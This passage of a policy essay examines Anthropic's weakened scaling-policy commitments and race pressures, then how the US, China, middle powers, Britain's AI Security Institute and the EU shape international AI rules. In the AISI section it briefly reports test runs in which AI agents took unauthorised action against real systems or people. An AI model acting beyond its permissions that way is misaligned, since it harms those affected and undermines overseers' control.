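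Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post about the new version. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its test results were too ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had described its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

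Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish safety goals, which it calls public rather than binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts review the reports in some circumstances. Readers can learn more from these reports than from a promise about the future, but the reports don't stop the company from doing anything.

The remaining promises to delay a model depend on what competitors do. They cover "highly capable" models, broadly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promised two kinds of delay:

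- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

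This is close to the result of the race model, in which a large lead or careful rivals make restraint practical. But neither promise covers the most dangerous case, in which two companies are level and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but doesn't promise to. This gap is no longer hypothetical, because in an amended share filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. With OpenAI and Google so close, it would struggle to show that no competitor will soon meet it too.

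Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have understood the policy as a promise to pause even if other developers didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied online that the company could have written the condition into the policy from the start, so the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was "of course massive". The critic has the stronger argument. A company that calls something a public commitment wants people to rely on it, and few would have relied on this one if they had expected it to lapse when rivals ignored it.

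Commercial competition was clearly part of the reason Anthropic eased its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The Pentagon probably wasn't a factor. The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth met Amodei, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year.

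The rewrite also weakened Anthropic as an example to others. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. OpenAI had reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. So two of the three leading companies have policies that let a careless competitor lower the standard for everyone.

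### Money that depends on speed

Anthropic's spending plans make a slowdown harder. The Information, a technology news site, estimated that the company signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that capital "bets on speed". Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's share filing and, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand.

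Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. NPR reported that it raised a record $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion from a private sale. Together with its earlier cash, this covers less than a third of the commitments. Anthropic can spread the payments over years, but most of the money will have to come from future customers and investors, who can go elsewhere if its models fall behind.

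Ordinary shareholders can't make Anthropic move faster just by voting for it. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance shareholders' returns against its public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

Pressure can still come from people inside the company. NPR put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If a delayed model cut the share price by a tenth, they would lose about $23 billion on paper. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests. Dubach considers the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth a partial offset, though the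 pledge doesn't bind the company.

At the listing ceremony Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure. That promise is stronger than the one in the scaling policy, which lets competitors' behaviour affect what Anthropic does. It is also hard to reconcile with the share filing. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not pace the frontier alone, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. A month later Amodei asked for a law to limit recursive self-improvement. The filing and the request are consistent if Anthropic wants a limit that applies to everyone, but together they mean that it plans to go ahead if there is no such law.

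OpenAI faces similar pressures. In June it filed preliminary papers to list its shares, though Altman said in September that it had delayed those plans. He has also said that this is a time for more caution, which suggests that recognising these pressures isn't enough to escape them.

### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei says Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead, and some cases support him. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It began offering Claude to the public in 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In February 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The company also accepted being blacklisted by the Pentagon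 rather than change its terms.

When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, it offered Amodei the top job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Of all the signals Amodei could have sent, Dubach thinks this one required the greatest sacrifice. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because an ambitious founder might also prefer to run his own company, and each co-founder's stake in Anthropic is now worth more than $20 billion.

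These choices are hard to explain if the company cares only about money. But most of them concern who may use a finished model, or when. None is known to have slowed work on the next model, and slowing that work is the restraint that matters most to the self-defeat argument.

### The case against joining the race

Critics in the AI safety community judge Anthropic by its stated purpose, which was to study the most capable models by staying close to the frontier without pushing it forward. After talking with its leaders, some early supporters believed it would release only models no better than those already available. Employees have since said that this was a priority at the time and never a commitment. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed its peers on most common tests, and it has pushed the frontier repeatedly since.

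The more radical critics trace the problem back to the founders' work at OpenAI. Several of Anthropic's founders helped OpenAI scale up its GPT models, which showed the world how well scaling worked. They then left and created another strong competitor. On this view, those two steps brought dangerous AI so much closer that no later safety research could compensate. Both steps increased competition, even though each could be defended as the responsible choice.

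The distrust has reached people who used to be allies. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Losing the trust of independent experts hurts a company that joins the race to gain influence, because those experts can vouch for its warnings.

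### The case for staying in it

Defenders answer that others would build powerful AI anyway. Investors have been eager to fund AI companies, so if a cautious team stays away, AI advances almost as fast and the people leading its development care less about safety. Discouraging careful researchers from joining has the same effect on a smaller scale. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who do not defend the industry, accept part of this argument. They say a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work without making the world safer.

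They also argue that a company loses its influence if it leaves the field. Anthropic says its policy forced it to develop better filters against biological weapons, and that some other companies have since adopted similar ones. A company that had withdrawn in 2023 could not have tested such filters on millions of users. Money also helps, because a company with large reserves can survive a delay that would ruin a poorer one. Amodei said the listing had put Anthropic in a stronger financial position to do the right thing.

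Every company can argue that others would build advanced AI anyway, which weakens the argument. Each may be right that its own withdrawal would change little, even though together they set the pace. The argument also becomes less true as a company moves ahead. If the leader stops, the best available AI stops improving until a rival catches up, though at present that may take only weeks.

### Which premises anyone can test

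Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed, so the largest claim on each side will remain a matter of judgement. Whether a cautious company accelerates its rivals is easier to study. If Claude's successes caused rivals to shorten their tests or bring releases forward, the rivals' internal schedules should show it, and courts or legislators could obtain those records. Amodei has conceded that being ahead accelerates the field, so the remaining dispute is over the size of the effect.

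The effect of money on restraint can also be tested, though comparing policies before and after a funding round proves little by itself. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment as it grew richer, but the political climate changed in the same period. A better test would be a case where an outside reviewer disputes Anthropic's account of a model's risks while customers are waiting for the model. Anthropic has agreed to let such reviewers publish their disagreements, so the public could see whether it released the model anyway.

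The value of a lead could also be tested. If Anthropic were clearly ahead with a highly capable model, its policy would require it to delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk. Releasing the model without a strong argument for its safety would count heavily against the idea that being ahead leads to restraint. A long delay would support the idea, but only for companies that can get that far ahead, and at most one can at a time.

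## Which countries shape the international rules on AI?

Governments could impose limits that no company will accept unless its rivals do, but only if enough countries agree on them. The United States and China are not writing those limits, despite their technical lead. American companies have the strongest models and Chinese companies the best open-weight ones, but in September 2026 neither government supported a call by more than twenty leaders for tighter control of frontier AI. Countries that build no frontier models have been more willing to propose rules, though few of those rules bind anyone who builds such models.

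### How powerful countries get their way

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner studied international agreements on broadcasting, satellites, radio frequencies and telecommunications. He argued that states usually recognized that they would gain from a common rule, but disagreed about which one. A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates the problem. Two countries each choose between standard A, which the first country prefers, and standard B, which the second prefers. Each cell gives the first country's payoff, then the second's.

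| | Second country uses A | Second country uses B |
|---|---|---|
| First country uses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First country uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both countries would rather share a standard than use different ones. If the first country can commit to standard A before the second chooses, the second will follow, because it gains 2 from sharing A and 0 from using a different standard. Krasner saw moving first as one use of power. A powerful state may also decide who takes part in the talks, or change what the other side stands to gain or lose.

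Now suppose the first country is so far ahead that it gets 3 from A whether or not anyone joins it. It then has no reason to bargain, and if A means having no international rule, the second country has to live without one. Something like this happened with satellite images. Many countries wanted others to get their consent before collecting or sharing images of their territory, but the United States had the satellites and went ahead without it. Poorer countries did better in talks on radio frequencies because any country can interfere with its neighbours' signals, which meant the strong states needed their cooperation.

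Frontier AI looks more like the satellites, because a country can train a model without anyone's permission and other countries can do little to stop it. But the two differ in the risk from accidents. A rogue AI agent from abroad could attack American computers, so even a leader that wants no rules for itself has some reason to want them for others.

Krasner's theory doesn't explain what makes a country powerful. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner argued that in economic regulation, a country's power comes from the size of its home market. Foreign companies adapt to the rules of a market they need, and a country with a large market can more easily do without any one foreign company. He predicted four outcomes, depending on who agrees with whom.

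| Do the great powers agree with each other? | Are other countries' interests close to those of a great power? | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Harmonised standards that most countries adopt |
| Yes | No | Club standards that the great powers agree on and press on others |
| No | Yes | Rival standards, each with its own followers |
| No | No | Sham standards that governments sign but don't enforce |

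Drezner's great powers were the United States and the European Union, whose market power the next section covers. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that a state can also coerce others by controlling a hub or product they depend on.

The United States has the best models, a huge market and strong control over the supply of chips, so it is rarely clear which of these mattered when it succeeds. The power of private companies makes this even harder to judge. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, pointed out that states retain formidable power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and companies, but that a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards.

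### What the United States has persuaded others to accept

In July 2025 the Trump administration opened its *America's AI Action Plan* with the prediction that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". This prediction is close to the claim that a technical lead brings influence, but it concerns how many people use a country's chips, models and software rather than who has the best model. The plan therefore called for exporting the American "stack", from hardware to applications and standards, to any country willing to join an American AI alliance.

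This could work the same way as a company's control over what it builds. A foreign ministry that uses American models gets whatever limits the developers trained into them. But Anthropic or OpenAI chose those limits, not the American government, and the plan put little emphasis on spreading ethical rules. It criticized international bodies for promoting burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct.

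The clearest American success concerns chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In 2023, under American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Both countries would probably not have adopted these binding rules otherwise, since the rules cost their own exporters sales.

The Dutch case also weakens the view that technical leadership brings control. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands has a bigger lead in that technology than any country has in AI models. The United States still strongly influenced who could buy ASML's machines, partly because they contain American technology and partly because the Netherlands relies on the United States for its security.

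American governments have seldom used chips to influence how others build AI. President Biden's administration came closest in January 2025, with a rule that would have given foreign data centres easier access to chips if they met American security standards. Trump withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. That December he agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. He could presumably have used the same leverage to obtain a promise about safety testing instead.

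The United States can also lead through diplomacy when it wants to. In March 2024 it sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution created no obligations, so it fits Drezner's description of a sham standard, although it may have helped to set the vocabulary of later texts.

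### Trump's refusal

Trump took the opposite approach on 22 September 2026, telling the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely instead (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The heads of the two leading American AI companies, Altman and Amodei, disagreed. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they were due to brief the UN Security Council the next day, at a session France had organised on the malicious use of AI and loss of control.

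The United States promoted an international text on AI in 2024 but, after a change of government, rejected international control in 2026. Krasner would expect a country to do this when it thinks it can get what it wants alone. The rejection doesn't show that the United States lacks norm-setting power, because it wasn't seeking a rule. But since its position changed while its technical lead stayed roughly the same, nobody can infer a country's influence over AI ethics from the strength of its models.

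The United States has also failed to block a UN decision on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the technology's risks and opportunities. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two. The United States, which called the panel an overreach, and Paraguay voted against. This counts against the claim that a technical lead is enough for influence. But the defeat was minor, because the panel can't regulate anyone, and the United States might have fought much harder against a body that could.

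### China's rules, diplomacy and open models

China regulated AI early, even though its companies were behind technically. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their output must reflect "core socialist values". In September 2025, China began requiring labels on AI-generated content.

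There is little sign that other countries copied these rules from China. Several have since adopted labelling requirements, but labels are an obvious response to deepfakes that governments could easily have thought of independently. China also hasn't used access to its market to impose its rules on the leading American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there, so China can't threaten to shut them out.

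In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, slightly more than the American resolution had attracted. A year later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai, and it has continued to press for one in 2026. Hosting the organisation could give China influence over its staff and agenda. To gain that influence, China would need other countries to join more than it would need the best models.

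The proposal may well appeal to governments that had no part in writing the existing texts, because they would get a vote in the new organisation. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN count in which only seven countries, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred countries were party to none.

It is less clear what norms China wants this organisation to promote. Roytburg reported that China, like the United States, abstained from supporting the leaders' call for control of frontier AI in September, although the call suggested an international institution that would set standards and enable verification. Perhaps China wants a body that concentrates on access and training, not one that might inspect Chinese developers, but its abstention alone doesn't prove that.

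Open-weight models give China a different kind of influence. When a university in Kenya or Brazil downloads a Chinese model, it also gets the developer's restrictions on what the model will discuss. Those restrictions are easier to undo than the ones in a closed model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Users without the skill or money for retraining are more likely to leave the model as it is.

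Chinese companies may have had more effect on the norm of openness. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been on "the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. The Trump administration's plan also encouraged American companies to release open models, partly because the administration thought such models could become global standards. Meta had argued for openness well before DeepSeek, so the idea wasn't Chinese, but this is a fairly good example of companies several months behind the frontier changing what a company at the frontier did.

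### What twenty AI middle powers require

An AI middle power hosts no frontier company but has some market, expertise or diplomatic weight. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched official texts from 19 countries and territories and the European Union for rules on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. They looked for rules in four areas: assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

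The study found 101 laws, guidelines and other documents, with 382 relevant provisions. Only 85 of these, or 22%, were in binding law, and more than half of those 85 were from the European Union and Brazil. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own.

Even binding provisions rarely apply to the companies that train models. Of the 136 provisions on testing, six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the model's developer. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's AI Framework Act, though the study's abstract mentions only the EU's. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow organisations to test themselves. Outside the EU, developers have no binding duty to report serious incidents.

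| Jurisdiction | Provisions found | Binding provisions | Binding duty on developers to test their models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | No |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | No |
| India | 20 | 1 | No |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | Yes |
| Israel | 8 | 0 | No |

Korea wrote fewer provisions than Britain, Japan or India, but went further in regulating developers. All of Britain's binding provisions come from laws on online safety and crime, which apply to platforms and offenders.

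These counts probably understate how much pressure the rules exert, because Schwab and colleagues coded what each text requires, not whether anybody obeys it. An expert on Japan told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI makes suppliers show that they have tested their systems. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. But both examples put pressure on a bank or a government supplier, which may be reselling another company's model. The study couldn't determine whether that pressure reaches the company that trained the model.

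The rules also differ too much to form an international standard. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and a model must also be state of the art and pose severe risks. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's extra duties but not Korea's. Jurisdictions agree even less about prohibitions. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 ban a use of AI and only 24 ban an ability. None sets a level of ability at which it takes effect.

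Among middle powers, the most demanding draft AI laws come from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria rather than the richest countries, so a country doesn't need a strong AI industry to write demanding rules. Their bills would require developers to assess risks and to have their models tested, which only the EU and Korea now require by law. None of these bills had passed by the end of July 2026.

Two experts on Chile's AI bill didn't expect it to pass in its existing form, but technical weakness may not be the reason. One said that universities, businesses and civil society groups had all opposed the government's revised text at public hearings, and both said that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. A Chilean company with the world's best model would probably have made these ordinary political problems worse by lobbying against the bill.

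### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has been more influential through testing than through law. AISI, the government institute that tested Mythos Preview, grew out of a task force that began in 2023 with £100 million. It tests what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards resist attack, and how much a model adds to what a person could achieve without it. Among the documents that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only AISI's description of its methods and the EU's code of practice include this last kind of test, called human uplift testing.

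The institute also finds things that companies might prefer not to publicise. In July 2026 it reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Two frontier companies published similar accounts that month. An outsider with access to models can therefore produce new evidence as well as check developers' claims.

Britain's AISI has probably helped to establish the norm that a government should be able to test frontier models itself. The summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023 launched safety institutes on several continents, according to Chesterman, and eleven of the jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study now have an evaluation body. Britain doesn't deserve all the credit, because the United States announced its own institute at about the same time. Britain is also unusually well placed for an outsider,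 because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives the government a pool of researchers with frontier experience to recruit from.

The institute has no legal powers and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. If it finds a dangerous ability, it can publish the result but can't make the company change the model. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the eleven jurisdictions with evaluation bodies, only the EU has one that can act on its findings.

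Parliament could remove this weakness by giving the institute legal powers, which would not require a British frontier model. A company might respond by withdrawing its product from Britain, so the strength of the law would depend more on the value of the British market, as Drezner's theory suggests, than on technical expertise.

Politics can also undo this kind of influence. Chesterman noted that within two years of Bletchley, both Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and that the next big summit, in Paris, had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action" in its title. Many attendees described the summit as more of a trade show than a forum for managing risk. The tests continued, but the governments had become less interested in acting on the results.

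### Calls from the UN and Paris

Interest in international rules on AI revived in 2026, after AI agents attacked real companies. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with leaders from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. They wanted companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. Under their proposal, governments would share reports of serious incidents, and UN members would explore an international institution that could set standards and bring states together when models crossed certain capability levels.

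None of the countries that signed at the launch hosts a frontier company. They are also a more varied group than those who usually write AI principles, with Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore alongside Germany and Canada. Their request for independent evaluators resembles the first step in Amodei's essay, published nine days earlier, and they welcome "recently launched initiatives", so they may have been following a frontier company on this point. Their proposal for an international institution goes beyond what he had promised on Anthropic's behalf, because it would give governments a role that doesn't depend on companies' goodwill.

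UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the next day that the countries leading in AI had to share information about emerging safety risks, according to Xinhua, and called for a multilateral framework for managing them. iNews24, a Korean news site, reported that he compared the danger to that of nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rivals still accepted the need to manage a shared threat.

The UN's scientific panel could supply some of the knowledge for such a framework. Yoshua Bengio, one of its co-chairs and among the most cited AI researchers in the world, was due to brief the Security Council in September. A report from the panel may carry more weight with some governments than one from an American company, since its members come from many countries and it has no models to sell. But AI companies hold most of the information the panel would like to have. The panel can't order them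 to hand over test results, so it depends on published evidence and what developers choose to share.

France has tried to make access to that evidence an international norm. In November Macron hosted talks in Paris and online with about 50 participants, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, he said they had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The talks produced a joint text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

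Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists the first signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Macron had thus persuaded two of the three leading companies to sign a text that their own government had not signed.

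It is harder to say whether Macron changed what the companies would do. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so that commitment was not new. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text lacked enforcement power. The Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is classed as a diplomatic statement and has only the legal force of one. A better test of French influence will be whether a signatory ever delays a model because an assessment under the common framework went badly.

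Chesterman argues that major changes to international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations, for example, followed the First World War, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The attacks of 2026 seem to have been serious enough to produce declarations within a few months, but not to bring the United States or China into a binding agreement. On his view, outsiders may need a workable plan ready before a worse incident, since there will be little time to write one afterwards.

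### Four strategies and the argument for swing states

The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies for middle powers to try to improve their position. The strategies affect both a country's control over the AI it uses and its influence on international rules, but they are more concerned with control.

A country can specialise in part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML and Taiwan has with TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. It can align with a superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has by trading capital and energy for access to American technology. It can also share resources with other countries, or hedge by combining products from several suppliers, as Japan does.

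Specialising gives a country something to withhold, but the history of ASML shows that a stronger ally may decide when to withhold it. Alignment with the United States hasn't stopped the Emirates from taking an independent position on AI rules. Their foreign minister signed the September call a day before Trump attacked international control. But the Emirates gave up little by signing, and they might behave differently if the United States made a country's access to chips depend on its vote.

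Macron told the General Assembly in September that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to develop an advanced open-source model together. This would reduce their dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. The proposal also supports part of the case for a technical lead, because it is based on the assumption that countries need a strong model of their own to be independent.

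Some analysts think other countries can benefit from the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2023 Jared Cohen of Goldman Sachs described "geopolitical swing states", countries that can work with both powers and have something both want, such as capital, minerals or a place in a supply chain. Applied to AI, the argument is that each power will offer swing states better terms to keep them away from the other, and that these states can also broker agreements between the two.

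In bargaining, a swing state is like a bank choosing between two AI companies, because its next best option limits what a supplier can demand. It therefore loses influence as the leader pulls ahead and gains influence when good open-weight models make switching easier.

A country with this kind of leverage still has to decide how to use it. The Emirates asked for chips and data centres, which is sensible for a government that wants economic growth but has not tightened anyone's safety standards.

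Brokering agreements between the leading powers has a better record on ethics. In November 2023 Britain got both the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Singapore later brought researchers from both countries together to agree on priorities for safety research. A broker needs the trust of both sides and enough expertise to draft something sensible. A technical lead might make the job harder, since neither superpower would want a serious competitor to run the talks. But a broker can only help with agreements that both sides are willing to make. The Bletchley Declaration contained no binding limits, and neither superpower was asking for any.

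### Leicht's case against relying on middle powers

Leicht, who argued that Anthropic's advocacy undermined its warnings, also thinks that people who work on AI governance have overestimated what middle powers can achieve, according to a summary by Schwab and colleagues. He thinks no international agreement can bind an American government that considers control over its own AI development a strategic necessity. Rules for foreign technology companies were easier to enforce when they attracted little political attention, but they now attract more. Countries without a frontier company suffer much of the disruption from AI and receive few of the gains, so they are getting weaker. He recommends that they focus on how people and organisations use AI within their borders.

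Trump's speech supports Leicht's point about American sovereignty, as does the fact that Korea is the only country in the study to have written its own binding testing requirement for developers. Schwab and colleagues respond that most middle powers already follow Leicht's advice, because their rules mainly concern deployment, government purchasing, platforms and banks. If they are right, the hope Leicht criticises is more common among researchers than among legislators.

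The gap in investment is the strongest evidence that middle powers can't gain influence simply by building their own AI models. According to Stanford's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 came to $109 billion in the United States, $9 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. Anthropic alone raised $107 billion from its share listing and private sale in November 2026, more than twenty times what investors put into all of British AI in 2024. A joint model like the one Macron proposes would need money on that scale for each new generation.

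Testing frontier models costs far less than building them. Britain started its task force with £100 million, roughly a thousandth of what Anthropic raised that month. For that money, Britain got an institute that can find dangerous abilities in the best models in the world, though not a model of its own or a share of the profits. So although the investment gap is a good reason not to chase the frontier, it gives countries little reason to give up on influencing safety norms.

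Middle powers mostly lack a way to make companies act on the results, and working together could help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with a strict testing rule would cost a developer $500 million a year, mainly by delaying releases, and that the developer earns $100 million a year in profit from each of eight countries. If one country adopted the rule alone, the developer would leave rather than comply. If all eight adopted the same rule and accepted one another's tests, leaving them all would cost $800 million a year, so the developer would comply. Separate rules with different thresholds, like those of the EU and Korea, reduce this advantage.

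Governments can do the same when they buy AI. Schwab and colleagues cite the argument that developers anywhere will respond if several large economies ask for the same things as buyers. Leicht distinguishes between purchasing rules that require evidence from any supplier and those that favour domestic suppliers, which he thinks would lead to protectionism and leave middle powers worse off. None of the rules in the study favours domestic suppliers. The United States would also find it harder to attack a common demand for evidence as a trade barrier, since an American company with good test results could meet it as easily as any other.

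## Can the European Union set rules for AI it does not build?

The European Union already has a single set of rules for 27 national markets, which a coalition of middle powers would have to negotiate. It hosts no frontier company, but in 2024 it adopted the AI Act. On its web page *AI Act*, the European Commission describes the law as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide and says it positions Europe "to play a leading role globally". The three leading American companies have since signed up to detailed European guidance for their models. But few foreign governments have copied the Act, and in 2026 the EU postponed some of its most important parts.

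### How European rules spread

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the name Brussels effect to the spread of European rules beyond the EU's borders because companies want access to its market. She argued that it depends on five conditions:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Officials have the expertise and legal powers to enforce the rules (regulatory capacity).
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the others too.
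- The rules apply to something that can't move away. Consumers stay where they are, but capital can leave.
- Selling a different version in each market costs more than selling the strict version everywhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call the Brussels effect de facto when companies change products they sell outside Europe and de jure when other governments adopt similar laws. The EU's 2018 data protection law, the GDPR, had both effects.

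Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns €500 million a year in Europe and that complying there costs it €200 million. Keeping a separate European version would cost another €150 million. If applying the rule everywhere else costs only €50 million, the company will apply it everywhere, because it keeps €250 million instead of €150 million. If applying the rule elsewhere costs €300 million, perhaps because it bans a feature that Americans pay for, the company will make a separate version for Europe. If it also earned only €300 million in Europe, it would lose money either way and do better to leave.

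A large market can therefore be enough to make a company comply in Europe, but not to make it change anything outside Europe.

### Does general-purpose AI meet the five conditions?

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They thought both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the EU's AI rules, and that Europe would have more influence than the United States or China. They expected the de facto effect mainly from large American companies whose products the Act calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants.

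The EU market is as attractive for AI as for earlier technologies. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) says that the market's size still matters and that it is more open to foreign developers than China's. Companies that have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing can't easily give up customers in 27 countries.

European customers can't move away. A developer can't avoid the EU's AI Act by training its models in Texas, because the Act also covers foreign companies that supply Europe or whose output people use there. But European start-ups and their investors can leave, which helps explain why the Act has worried European politicians more than it has deterred American companies.

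The rules are also stricter than American federal law. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), every developer of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control.

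Regulatory capacity is the weakest of the five. On paper, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has had strong powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order changes. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

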